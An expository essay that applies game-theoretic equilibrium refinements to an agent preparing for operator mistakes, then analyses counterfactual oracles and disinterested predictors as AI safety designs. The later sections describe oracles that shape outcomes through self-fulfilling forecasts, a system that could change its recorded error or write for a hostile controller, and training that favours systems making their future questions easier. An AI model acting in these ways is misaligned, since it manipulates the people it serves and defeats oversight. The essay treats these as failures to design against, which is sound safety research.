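Engineers can sometimes measure how often a noisy wire fails. If the rare event is instead a person's mistake, such as pressing the wrong button, the agent can use what it knows about that person's interests to judge which mistakes are likely. Game theorists have worked on this problem for decades, because in many games a player's best move depends only on what happens after another player's error.

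Suppose an operator has three buttons, left (L), middle (M) and right (R). The operator's payoff depends only on which button it presses. The agent chooses between two actions, a and b, without seeing which button the operator presses.

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's payoff | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff from a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff from b | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Here X is the event that the operator presses M or R, and the constant C is 0.

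A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could gain by changing only their own. In any Nash equilibrium of this game, the operator presses L, which gives the operator a higher payoff than the other buttons whatever the agent does. The agent then gets 0 from both a and b, so it can choose either one or pick at random. Admissibility excludes any option that is never better than some other option and sometimes worse. It excludes neither action here, because a is better if the operator presses M and b is better if the operator presses R.

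The agent needs to know how likely the two mistakes are relative to each other. Action a is worth P(M) and b is worth 10 × P(R), so b is better exactly when R is more than a tenth as likely as M.

### Trembling hands

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, dealt with such cases by supposing that every player's hand might tremble. A tremble is a small chance that a player makes a move they did not intend. To find what Selten called a perfect equilibrium:

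1. Require every player to give each of their actions at least some small probability.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game with this restriction.
3. Let the required probabilities shrink to zero and see what the equilibria approach.

A combination of strategies is perfect if at least one way of shrinking the trembles leads to it. In the operator game, different ways of shrinking them lead to different answers. Let δ be a small number that shrinks to zero.

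| Probability of M | Probability of R | Value of a | Value of b | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | δ | δ | 10δ | b |
| δ² | δ | δ² | 10δ | b |
| δ | δ/10 | δ | δ | either |
| δ | δ² | δ | 10δ² | a, once δ is below 1/10 |

Both a and b are therefore part of a perfect equilibrium, and so is any random mixture of them. But if the agent also had an action c that yields 9 at R and 0 otherwise, no perfect equilibrium would include c. Nash equilibrium permits c, but any tremble towards R makes b better than c. In a two-player game, a Nash equilibrium is perfect exactly when both strategies are admissible.

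### Costlier mistakes

Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, added a restriction on the trembles. If one action is worse for a player than another, given what the others are doing, the player must take the worse action with at most δ times the probability of the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such strategies as δ shrinks to zero. Myerson proved that every proper equilibrium is perfect and that at least one always exists.

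The operator gets 1 less from pressing M than from pressing L, and 3 less from pressing R. R is the worse mistake, so it must be at most δ times as likely as M, which makes b worth at most 10δ times as much as a. When δ is below a tenth, the agent prefers a. In the only proper equilibrium, the operator presses L and the agent chooses a.

This depends on worse mistakes being incomparably rarer than minor ones, and people's mistakes probably don't work that way. Somebody who knows that R is a disaster may take more care to avoid it. But if R is next to L and M is at the far end of the panel, a slip of the finger will hit R more often than M. Suppose the operator presses M once in 1,000 times and R once in 5,000. The worse mistake is rarer, but a is worth 0.001 and b is worth 0.002, so an agent that follows the proper equilibrium and chooses a can expect only half of what b would give it.

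A smoother assumption is that each extra unit of payoff lost through a mistake makes that mistake k times rarer. R loses two more units than M, so M is k² times as likely, and a is better only if k² is above 10, which means k is above about 3.2. Proper equilibrium gives the answer for an extremely large k, whatever the real k is.

### Moves that should never be reached

In a variant of this game, the operator moves first. If the operator presses L, the game ends. If the operator presses M or R, the agent learns that one of the two was pressed, but not which, and then chooses. In a Nash equilibrium, the agent can still plan anything, even c, because it doesn't expect to have to carry out the plan.

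Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium (1982) is meant for such moves. As Blume and colleagues describe it in their overview of lexicographic choice, a player must have beliefs about earlier play at every point where they might have to move, including points that the equilibrium never reaches. The player's plan must be the best one given those beliefs, and the beliefs must fit the players' strategies. In the standard definition, beliefs fit if they are the limit of beliefs calculated from strategies that give every action a positive probability.

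Let p be the probability the agent assigns to the operator having pressed M, once the agent learns that the operator did not press L. Action a is worth p, b is worth 10(1 − p) and c is worth 9(1 − p). If p is below 1, b is better than c, and if p is 1, a is better than c. So the agent never plans to choose c. But any value of p is consistent with some kind of tremble, so the agent may choose either a, if p is at least 10/11, or b, if p is at most 10/11.

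Kreps and Wilson also considered a condition called lexicographic consistency, in which a player has an ordered list of theories about how everyone is playing. The player uses the first theory to form beliefs at every point that play could reach under it, the second theory at any remaining points that play could reach under that one, and so on. The agent's first theory could be that the operator presses L, and its second that the operator presses M. On learning that the button was not L, the agent would switch to the second theory and choose a.

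This works only because the agent can wait. In the original game, the agent has to choose before it learns anything, while it still believes that the operator presses L, so sequential equilibrium permits even c. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, explain that players in a sequential equilibrium use their later theories only if events contradict the earlier ones. A player with a lexicographic probability system (LPS), an ordered list of distributions in which later ones break ties, takes all of them into account from the start. Sequential equilibrium therefore doesn't help an agent that has to prepare for X in advance.

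The difference between the two approaches rarely matters in ordinary games. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* reports that perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide in generic games, roughly all games except those whose payoffs happen to match exactly. But an agent with a constant payoff outside X has matching payoffs by design, so its games can easily be exceptions.

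### Trembles as a list of theories

Trembles are an awkward foundation for a theory of rational choice, because every player has to imagine an infinite sequence of slightly different games. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel replace the sequence with a lexicographic probability system (LPS) for each player over what the other players will do.

They prove that little is lost by doing so. Any sequence of trembles in a finite game contains a subsequence that one can write as an LPS with shrinking weights. With three distributions p₁, p₂ and p₃, the trembling strategy is

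(1 − r₁)p₁ + r₁[(1 − r₂)p₂ + r₂p₃],

where r₁ and r₂ shrink to zero. Suppose the agent's list is L, then M, then R, and both weights are 0.01. The operator then presses L with probability 0.99, M with probability 0.0099 and R with probability 0.0001. If both weights shrink to 0.001, the probability of M falls to about one in 1,000 and that of R to one in a million.

Blume and colleagues define a lexicographic Nash equilibrium by two conditions. Each player's first distribution has to match what the others actually do, and any action to which it gives positive probability must be the best one for the player who takes it, judged by that player's own LPS. Without further conditions, this permits the same strategies as Nash equilibrium. For two players, the refinements then correspond to restrictions on the lists:

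- An equilibrium is perfect exactly when some lists support it that rule nothing out, so that every action of the other player has positive probability somewhere on the list.
- It is proper exactly when some such lists also respect preferences. If the operator prefers M to R, M must appear on the agent's list earlier than R does, which makes it "infinitely more likely".

| Agent's list | Rules nothing out | Respects the operator's preferences | Best choice among a, b and c |
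|---|---|---|---|
| L | no | no | any of them |
| L, then M or R with equal probability | yes | no | b |
| L, then R, then M | yes | no | b |
| L, then M, then R | yes | yes | a |

The agent is equally certain of L in all four rows, and its choice between a and b depends only on the last two distributions, which it almost certainly never uses to predict anything. Proper equilibrium derives the order of the mistakes from the operator's payoffs, so the designer needs to know how the operator ranks M and R, but not how often either happens.

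An agent with the last list would still choose a if b's payoff at R were a trillion instead of 10, because earlier distributions take strict priority. With ordinary trembles, that payoff would make b better unless R were less than a trillionth as likely as M.

### Mistakes by more than one person

With three or more players, lists that rule nothing out guarantee only that each player's strategy is admissible. Blume and colleagues need two more conditions to get perfect equilibrium, and a third, respect for preferences, to get proper equilibrium.

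One requirement is a common prior, which means that all the players' lists must come from a single list covering everyone's actions. Two AI systems working with the same operator therefore can't disagree about which of the operator's mistakes is more likely. The other is strong independence, which requires a way of shrinking the weights that keeps different players' mistakes independent at every step.

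Suppose two operators work at separate panels, each with one right button and one wrong one. The agent can choose d, which yields 1 if exactly one operator presses the wrong button, or e, which yields 10 if both do. If each operator makes a mistake with probability δ, independently of the other, d is worth 2δ(1 − δ) and e is worth 10δ². When δ is 0.01, d is worth 0.0198 and e is worth 0.001. The agent prefers d whenever δ is below 1/6, so perfect equilibrium requires it to choose d.

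Now suppose the operators make mistakes only because somebody has mislabelled both panels, which happens one time in 100. Then either both press the wrong button or neither does, so d is worth nothing and e is worth 0.1. Each operator still makes a mistake one time in 100, but the mistakes are no longer independent, so an agent that follows perfect equilibrium chooses the wrong action.

A test for the weakest kind of independence would miss this, just as it would miss a link between X and sabotage. Blume and colleagues call strong independence a stringent requirement and say it is perhaps not completely convincing as a principle of decision theory. Designers who assume it are making a factual claim that the people around the agent have no common cause of error, such as shared training, shared software or a bad night that affected them all.

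Proper equilibrium also doesn't determine whether one player's small mistake is more likely than another's large one, because it ranks each player's mistakes separately, by how much they lower that player's payoff. *Extended Proper Equilibrium* (2021) adds such comparisons. For example, everyone must consider mistakes that leave a player's own payoff unchanged more likely than mistakes that lower it, even if different players make them. In two-player games, the new concept gives the same answers as proper equilibrium.

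### An extra button that nobody should press

Proper equilibrium gave the agent a definite answer in the operator game. To see how reliable that answer is, add a fourth button, N.

| | L | N | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's payoff | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff from a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent's payoff from b | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The operator has no reason to press N, which always gives it half a unit less than L. But N is now the mistake that loses the operator the least, so it must be infinitely more likely than M. The agent therefore compares a and b at N before it considers M, and b is better at N. The only proper equilibrium is now L and b, although nothing about L, M or R has changed.

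The exact payoff of N also matters more than it should. If N is worth 2.01 to the operator, the agent chooses b. If N is worth 1.99, M is again the mistake that loses the operator the least, and the agent chooses a. Under the smoother assumption, where a mistake becomes ten times rarer for each unit of payoff it loses, N and M are almost equally likely in both cases. Action b is then slightly better in both, because it also benefits when the operator occasionally plays R.

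Myerson introduced proper equilibrium partly because perfect equilibrium had a similar defect. Dán (2025) describes Myerson's example in *Computational Game Theory*. Two players each choose between two actions, and both get 1 if they both choose the first and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the second action is a Nash equilibrium but not a perfect one, because the first action is better if there is any chance that the other player chooses it by mistake. Myerson then gives each player a third action that makes both players lose 7 or 9, depending on what the other player does.

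The bad equilibrium now becomes perfect. Suppose a player expects the other to choose the second action but to tremble to the first and third with probability δ each. The second action is then better, because it is worth −7δ while the first is worth δ − 9δ = −8δ. Proper equilibrium removes this result because a mistaken choice of the third action loses far more than a mistaken choice of the first, so it must be far rarer. The operator game shows that an action nobody should take can still affect a proper equilibrium if the loss from taking it is small enough.

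Blume and colleagues' characterisation shows that a proper equilibrium remains proper after we delete the actions that a player likes least. The agent still chooses b after we remove R from the four-button panel, and also after we then remove M. But removing N, which is in the middle of the operator's ranking, changes the agent's choice to a.

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens objected to this kind of sensitivity in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986). They argued that a solution should not change when a game gains an action that merely duplicates a random mixture of existing ones. N is not such a mixture, but a button labelled "random" that makes a computer press L nine times in ten and R one time in ten would be. This button is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the operator. It gives the agent nothing if the agent chooses a and 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it chooses b. The operator could already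 do the same by rolling a ten-sided die, yet adding the button changes the proper choice from a to b.

Kohlberg and Mertens proposed looking for stable sets of equilibria instead of single ones. Roughly, a set is stable if the game has an equilibrium close to it under any small trembles, and no smaller set has this property. In the three-button game, trembles that favour M leave only equilibria close to (L, a), and trembles that favour R leave only equilibria close to (L, b), so the stable set must contain both. Adding N or the random button doesn't change the stable set.

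Stable sets are also robust to deleting actions in any order. If an action is a poor response in every equilibrium of a stable set, the game without that action has a stable set contained in the original. Removing M from the operator game leaves a stable set with L and b, and removing R leaves one with L and a. The original set must therefore include both a and b, so it gives the agent no basis for choosing between them.

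The objection is less damaging for an agent that faces a real panel. An extra button gives the operator a new way to slip, so adding one may well change which mistake the agent should prepare for. An operator can press "random" by accident, whereas rolling a die to choose a button takes deliberate effort. A designer needs to know how often people actually press each button, but proper equilibrium instead uses a ranking of mistakes by how much they harm the player who makes them.

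### Ruling nothing out while trusting the operator

An equilibrium assumes that the agent already knows what the operator will do. Another approach is to ask what each player would do if both were rational, each thought the other was, and so on. The economist Larry Samuelson pointed out in 1992 that this approach conflicts with caution. A cautious agent should give M and R positive probability, because otherwise it has no reason to reject an inadmissible action such as c. But if it thinks the operator is rational, it should give L a probability of one.

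Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, use LPSs to reconcile the two. In their definition, a player assumes an event if the player considers it infinitely more likely than not. If the agent puts L in its first distribution and M and R in later ones, it assumes that the operator is rational without excluding either mistake.

Brandenburger and colleagues call a player rational if the player rules nothing out and chooses the best action by the resulting LPS. An operator can therefore be irrational either by choosing badly or by choosing well according to beliefs that rule something out. They argue that a player who considers everything possible should also consider it possible that the other player does not.

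They then add further levels. The agent is rational, assumes that the operator is rational, assumes that the operator is rational and assumes that the agent is, and so on without end, and the same holds for the operator. They call this rationality and common assumption of rationality. The strategies that players can use under it always form what they call a self-admissible set, which has three properties:

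1. Every strategy in the set is admissible in the whole game.
2. Every strategy in the set is still admissible when the other player can use only strategies in the set.
3. If a strategy in the set gives a player the same payoffs as some mixture of that player's strategies, the strategies in the mixture also belong to the set.

Conversely, for every self-admissible set, there is some description of the players' possible beliefs under which they play exactly the strategies in that set.

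In the operator game, self-admissibility doesn't determine whether to choose a or b. L with a, L with b, and L with both are all self-admissible sets. Pressing M and pressing R are both irrational, so we can't infer which is more likely from the assumption that the operator is rational.

The approach is more informative if one of the apparent mistakes might be deliberate. Suppose the operator's payoff from R is 4 when the agent chooses b and still 0 when the agent chooses a, with all other payoffs unchanged.

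| | Operator's payoff if the agent chooses a | Operator's payoff if the agent chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| L | 3 | 3 |
| M | 2 | 2 |
| R | 0 | 4 |

M is still irrational whatever the operator believes, but R is now the best button for an operator who expects b. Repeatedly removing inadmissible strategies leads to a single outcome:

1. M is always worse than L, so remove M.
2. With only L and R left, b is never worse than a and is better at R, so remove a.
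3. With only b left, R pays the operator 4 and L pays 3, so remove L.

This leaves R and b. If both players reason this far, the operator will play R, which before this change was a mistake the operator would almost never make.

Proper equilibrium, unlike repeated elimination, allows the agent to choose a. If the operator expects a, R is worth 0 to it and M is worth 2, so R is the worse mistake and therefore the less likely one. The agent should then prepare for M by choosing a, which makes the operator's expectation correct. L with a is therefore a proper equilibrium, although R with b is one too. The two methods differ in what the agent should conclude if the operator doesn't press L. Under the proper equilibrium with a, the agent concludes that the operator made a slip, probably by pressing M, whereas under repeated elimination it concludes that the operator meant to press R, since no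 rational operator would press M.

Brandenburger and colleagues discuss a game with the same structure and find that the answer depends on which beliefs the players consider possible. They regard limits on these beliefs as the context in which a game takes place, reflecting the players' earlier experience. If everyone takes it for granted that the operator expects a, perhaps because operators at this plant always have, then no rational operator would press R or M. The agent is therefore free to consider M more likely and choose a. But if the agent also considers an operator who expects b, it has to treat R as infinitely more likely than M, because pressing R would be rational for that operator.

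They call a description of the players' possible beliefs complete if it includes every LPS that rules nothing out and at least one that rules something out. With a complete description, rationality and m levels of assumption lead to exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of elimination. The changed operator game needs three rounds, so two levels of assumption are enough.

### Reasoning without end

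Brandenburger and colleagues proved that no players can satisfy all the levels at once if the description is complete and continuous and at least one player has something at stake in their own choice. Continuity means, roughly, that similar types of player have similar beliefs. Under these conditions, we can't assume that players satisfy all the levels in order to explain why they would use the strategies that survive every round of elimination.

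This is because an LPS is a finite list. To assume an event, the agent must place everything inside the event earlier on its list than everything outside it. Each new level of assumption describes a smaller event, which must come even earlier. After finitely many levels, the agent reaches the first distribution on its list and can't place the next event any earlier. With a more limited description of the players, the events can stop shrinking, and the problem doesn't arise.

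This limits a general theory more than it limits any particular agent. A finite game has finitely many strategies to eliminate, so some finite number of levels is always enough. An agent that works for one operator at one panel doesn't need to reason any further.

Brandenburger and colleagues did not know whether their result depended on continuity. Keisler and Lee (2011) showed in *Common Assumption of Rationality* that it does. They proved that some complete but discontinuous descriptions allow players to satisfy all the levels, and that these players then use only strategies that survive every round of elimination. They also proved that each of these descriptions has the same types and beliefs as some complete and continuous one. This suggests that the obstacle depends less on what the players believe than on which types count as close to one another, which affects what it means to assume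 an event when there are infinitely many types.

Barelli and Galanis (2010), in *Admissibility and Event-Rationality*, instead took the impossibility result to suggest that repeatedly removing inadmissible strategies requires players to know something about each other beforehand. That makes it a stronger requirement than removing only strategies that are worse in every case. In their alternative, each player has ordinary probabilities and a separate list of events for breaking ties. The agent could then be certain of L and still have a reason to choose between a and b. It chooses a if the first event on its list is that the operator presses M, and b if the first event is that the operator presses R. Somebody has to decide what goes on the list, as with the second distribution in an LPS.

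## Learning from rewards that come rarely

An agent can prepare for X without ever seeing it happen if its designers have given it a model of the world. It works out u(a) from the model, and ε doesn't affect its choice. Many AI systems instead get their behaviour from training, which adjusts them according to the rewards they receive. If the reward varies only when X happens, they learn only then, and ε determines how long learning takes.

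If a system needs 5,000 informative rewards and each comes from one episode (a complete run of the task), it needs about 5,000/ε episodes.

| ε | Episodes needed | Time at a million episodes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 500,000 | half a second |
| 10^-9 | 5 × 10^12 | about two months |
| 10^-100 | 5 × 10^103 | about 10^90 years |

Only a simulation could run that fast. If each episode is a question about next week's share prices, and people ask 1,000 of them a week, even the first row would take almost ten years.

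Designers can avoid this loss by separating learning from planning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a question-answering AI that plans using a "planning world", a modified model in which nobody reads its answer. The rare event happens only in this model, so nobody has to hide real answers, whatever the value of ε. But the model has to be right about what happens when nobody reads an answer, and the AI has no examples to learn this from if people always read its answers.

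### A forecaster rewarded only when nobody reads it

An oracle is an AI that can only answer questions. If its reward depends on accuracy, and people act on its answers, it can do well by making its answers come true. A forecast that a company will fail may cause the failure by frightening off investors. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this because it earns a reward only when an erasure event hides its answer from everyone.

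Let F be the quantity the oracle forecasts, such as a company's profit, and let the oracle's action a be its forecast. If the erasure event X occurs, the oracle gets a score S(F, a), and otherwise it gets zero. Its expected reward is ε × u(a), where ε is the probability of X and u(a) is the oracle's average score when X occurs.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the highest average score by forecasting the average of F. Any smooth, strictly convex function g (one whose graph always curves upwards) provides such a rule:

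S(F, a) = g(a) + (F − a) × g′(a),

where g′(a) is the slope of g at a. To see why it works, write m for E[F | X], the average of F over the worlds where nobody reads the forecast. The average score is then

u(a) = g(a) + (m − a) × g′(a).

The average score u(a) is the height, at m, of the line tangent to the graph of g at a. Because g is strictly convex, its graph lies above each tangent line except where they touch. So u(a) is less than g(m) unless a equals m, and the oracle forecasts m. For example, if g(a) is a² and m is 10, a forecast of 10 scores 100 on average, while forecasts of 8 and 13 score 96 and 91.

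The proof requires that m not depend on the oracle's forecast. This holds because nobody reads the forecast when X happens. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this with two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the forecast and one in which they don't, and the reward depends only on the second.

With g(a) = a², the score is F² − (F − a)². The oracle can't affect F² when it forecasts a fixed quantity, so designers could equally use the negative squared error, −(F − a)². This no longer holds if the oracle also chooses what to forecast. For example, it might have to name the most likely winner of an election and give that candidate's chance of winning. F is then 1 if the named candidate wins and 0 otherwise.

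| Candidate's chance of winning | Best average score with g(a) = a² | Best average score with −(F − a)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.16 |

The oracle names the favourite under the first rule but the outsider under the second, because an outsider's result is easier to predict. It could even get a perfect score under the second rule by naming someone who isn't standing and giving them no chance of winning. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require g to be increasing for questions of this kind, and use the first rule.

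People also have to make sure that an erasure event produces an outcome to score. If they ask whether a medical treatment works, but would test it only after seeing a favourable answer, the system can't score a hidden answer. So they have to commit to testing the treatment whenever an erasure event happens. In the blog post *Contest*, which offered prizes in 2019 for good questions to ask an oracle, Armstrong gives the example of choosing which of a million research projects to fund. The funders promise that if they don't see the answer, they will fund two randomly chosen teams for a year and compare them. They then ask which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival.

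### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea in 2017 with a small neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units. It forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, company number i made a profit of 26 − i, so the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If people did see it, the forecast partly fulfilled itself, and the profit was

0.7m + 0.6a,

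where m is the profit the company would have made with no published forecast, and a is the forecast.

The network learned only from erasure events. Its error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. The rule shows how large the second error should be. A fully trained network forecasts m, so publishing the forecast raises the profit to 1.3m, and the forecast is too low by 0.3m. The squared error is 0.09m². The average of m² over profits from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error is

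0.09 × 212.5 = 19.125.

For a typical company, the published forecast is therefore wrong by about 4.4.

More training can't reduce this error, because the network's answer to the question is correct. Investors who know the rule can multiply the forecast by 1.3 themselves, as long as they keep the result private. If they publish it, profits rise again, to 0.7m + 0.6 × 1.3m = 1.48m.

A network that learned from published forecasts would remove the error differently, by settling on the forecast that is still right after everyone has read it. That forecast satisfies a = 0.7m + 0.6a, so a = 1.75m, which is 17.5 for a company with m = 10. This is harmless if higher profits are good for everyone, but an equally accurate forecaster could bankrupt a healthy company by predicting that it will fail.

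### Whether to count the zeros

The formula gives the oracle a reward of zero whenever people read its answer. In an online discussion of the design, one participant worried that so many zeros would teach the oracle the wrong thing, and wanted to leave those episodes out of training. According to this participant, Armstrong thought a zero would have the same effect as skipping the episode, or would at worst slow the learning.

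For the network in the experiment, the two are the same. Training follows the slope of the reward, and a reward that is zero for every forecast has no slope. The answer is less obvious for an oracle that learns by trial and error. A policy-gradient method picks each answer a with some probability π(a), observes the reward R, and changes the oracle's parameters by

α × (R − B) × ∇log π(a).

Here α is the step size, and ∇log π(a) is the direction of change that increases the probability of answer a. B is a baseline, usually some average of past rewards. Subtracting it makes an answer more likely if it does better than usual and less likely if it does worse.

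| | Change after an erasure event | Change after an ordinary episode |
|---|---|---|
| Count zeros, no baseline | α × S × ∇log π(a) | none |
| Count zeros, baseline B | α × (S − B) × ∇log π(a) | −α × B × ∇log π(a) |
| Skip ordinary episodes, baseline B | α × (S − B) × ∇log π(a) | none |

As Armstrong thought, a reward of zero changes nothing if training uses no baseline. But if training subtracts a positive baseline from the reward, each ordinary episode makes the oracle less likely to repeat the answer it has just given, however good that answer was.

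These changes cancel out on average. The average of ∇log π(a) is the sum of π(a) × ∇log π(a) over all answers, which equals the sum of ∇π(a). This is the gradient of the total probability of all answers, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. All three methods therefore push the oracle in the same direction on average, as long as neither the erasure events nor the baseline depends on the answer, but they add different amounts of random movement.

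Suppose the oracle chooses between a right answer that scores 1 and a wrong one that scores 0, and starts out equally likely to give either. Its only parameter is the logarithm of the odds of the right answer, and ε is 1/100. The table shows how many episodes it takes for the expected progress to match the typical size of the random movement.

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Skip ordinary episodes, baseline 0.5 | about 100 |
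| Count zeros, no baseline | about 200 |
| Count zeros, baseline 0.005 | about 200 |
| Count zeros, baseline 0.5 | about 10,000 |

The baseline of 0.005 is the average reward over all episodes, and 0.5 is the average over erasure events alone. A program that averages every reward therefore gets a harmless baseline. A program that includes the zero rewards but uses the average over erasure events as its baseline needs about 1/ε² episodes instead of 1/ε. If ε were one in a billion, it would need about 10^18 episodes instead of a billion.

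For the same reason, the constant C affects a learner, although it makes no difference to a planner. If ordinary episodes gave a reward of 4 instead of 0, each would change the parameters by α × (4 − B) × ∇log π(a). Without a baseline (B = 0), almost every episode would then move the learner's parameters in a random direction.

Zeros from ordinary episodes can mislead a learner that keeps an average reward for each answer and picks the answer with the highest average. If the score is −(F − a)², zero is a perfect score. With ε at 1/100, an answer tried 50 times has a 60% chance of never having coincided with an erasure event. Its average is then still zero, so the learner picks it over answers that have received real scores. Skipping ordinary episodes prevents this and has no drawback, so the participant who wanted to leave them out had the better rule, even though the zeros are often harmless.

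### Training on randomly chosen episodes

Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the design is close to supervised learning, an ordinary way of training AI. In supervised learning, a system gives an output for each example, and training moves the output closer to a correct label. Here the label is whatever happened while the forecast was hidden, and a simple program measures how far the forecast was from that outcome. Training continues indefinitely on randomly selected episodes.

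Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, which Dai draws on here, proposes waiting until the system has given its output to decide whether to train on an example. If the system can't predict that decision, its training examples can't differ noticeably from the ones people rely on. The concert robot is in the same position when it doesn't know which visitors a human will check. A system trained only on old data has no such protection, because the world may have changed since, or the data may contain coincidences that no longer hold.

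This guarantee applies to average behaviour, so it gives little protection against rare disasters. Suppose the oracle occasionally writes an answer that would do terrible harm if anyone read it. With ε at 1/100, people will read 99 of these answers on average before an erasure event hides one. Readers are also in danger at the start, when the oracle's answers are close to random. Hiding every answer for the first 5,000 episodes avoids this danger and shortens the initial training from 500,000 episodes to 5,000. After that, erasure events are needed only to keep the oracle up to date.

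Dai objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling their oracles safe, because several problems remain. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training signal, and write what that controller would reward. Training might also produce a system with a goal other than minimizing the distance between its forecast and the label, such as minimizing the number that the computer records for that distance. The two goals lead to the same behaviour until the system finds a way to change the record.

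Whether the oracle cares about only one episode depends on how it is trained. A commenter on Dai's post imagines a method that leaves a system unchanged after every success and scrambles its parameters after every failure. The method scores each episode separately, but in the long run it keeps only systems that succeed every time. A system that made its later questions easier would be especially likely to survive. Another commenter replied that most methods in common use are known to optimise each episode on its own. Gradient descent, for example, pushes a system away from any behaviour that sacrifices accuracy now for easier questions later.

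### Several oracles at once

A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but people may still read another oracle's. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own forecast is hidden and the other company's is public. If the public forecast affects prices, each oracle has to take the other's forecast into account.

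The company experiment shows how much this matters. Take a company with m = 10, and suppose investors respond to the average of the forecasts they can read. There are two oracles, each with its own independent erasure events. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, investors almost always still see the second's. If both forecast a, then

a = (1 − ε) × (7 + 0.6a) + ε × 10,

which gives a = (7 + 3ε)/(0.4 + 0.6ε).

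| ε | Forecast with separate erasure events | Forecast with shared erasure events |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12.1 | 10 |
| 1/10 | 15.9 | 10 |
| 1/100 | 17.3 | 10 |
| 10^-9 | 17.5 | 10 |

With ε at 1/100, the two oracles end up close to 17.5, the self-fulfilling forecast that erasure was supposed to prevent. If both start at 10, each learns from its own erasure events that profits are about 13, because investors are reading the other's forecast of 10. Once both forecast 13, profits rise to 14.8, then to 15.9, and so on. This happens even though neither oracle is trying to influence investors. Rarer erasure events make the problem worse, because both forecasts are less likely to be hidden at once.

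The solution is to share erasure events, so that one random draw hides every oracle's forecast on the same question. Each oracle then learns what happens when investors read no forecast at all, and both settle on 10. A commenter on Dai's post notes that everyone must agree on the same source of random numbers. That would be hard for rival companies, which may not know about each other's oracles. Sharing erasures also means everyone loses their forecasts at the same moment, perhaps when they need them most.

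Without an agreement, each oracle could learn only from episodes in which both forecasts are hidden. This also gives the right answer, but such episodes occur with probability ε². If ε is 1/100, collecting 5,000 of them takes 50 million episodes, and with three oracles it takes 5 billion.

The same problem arises with a single user. Someone who loses an answer to an erasure event will be tempted to ask a second oracle, and the first oracle will then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people would obey, since they could easily ask the same thing in different words. In a discussion of the blog post *Oracle paper*, a reader suggested that the oracle could instead assume that all its future answers will be hidden too. Armstrong replied that n erasure events in a row have a probability of ε^n and would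 probably make the user behave very strangely, which would then affect every forecast. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller, so that users rarely lose an answer. But the oracle then takes longer to train.

Oracles can also affect one another across time. Suppose people ask an oracle to predict the most useful message they could send themselves from a week in the future. If they are still using oracles during that week, the message may repeat another oracle's prediction about the week after, and so on. A dangerous AI that arises years later could pass its own message back along the chain. Commenters on *Contest* suggest that after an erasure event, people should stop using oracles for the period the hidden forecast covers. Insurance could pay for the interruption. For a one-week forecast with ε at 1/100, people would go without oracles for about one week in every hundred.

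### Predictors trained to ignore their own effects

Researchers have recently tried to design a predictor that has no interest in its own influence, without waiting for rare events. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without having goals in it. The paper acknowledges that even a pure predictor might be able to choose among several self-fulfilling prophecies.

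In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose removing that choice from the predictor. They train it on a fixed set of data to estimate how likely each statement is, given those data. Nothing that happens after people read a prediction may affect the training, including the decision about which version of the predictor to keep. The predictor can still answer questions about what would happen if people read a particular forecast. It treats the forecast as set from outside, as causal indifference does with a shutdown request.

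A separate program decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast that would still be right after people read it. If there are several, it chooses between them using rules that people wrote and can inspect. One rule is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. For the company with m = 10, the only forecast that remains right is 17.5.

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to show what their training is meant to prevent. A counter moves up or down one step at a time. The chance that it moves up is whatever the predictor has forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could forecast 3/4 whenever the counter is below 5 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and drive it to 5 without being wrong. Their consequence-invariance condition requires a predictor to treat equally likely futures alike if they share a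 past. If it forecasts 3/4 at −3, it has to forecast 1/4 at +3, so it can't drive the counter to 5. It could still drive the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. If the steps are fair when nobody reads a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would always forecast 1/2, so it wouldn't push the counter in either direction.

Unlike the counterfactual oracle, the 2026 design doesn't need to hide any answers, so no small ε slows its training, and its forecasts describe the actual world. But it is much further from being built. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for turning raw text into suitable data but don't give a finished method. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue that both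 numbers are small but don't measure either. Their result covers only one predictor, and they leave the interaction of several to future work, so the problem of the two oracles remains.

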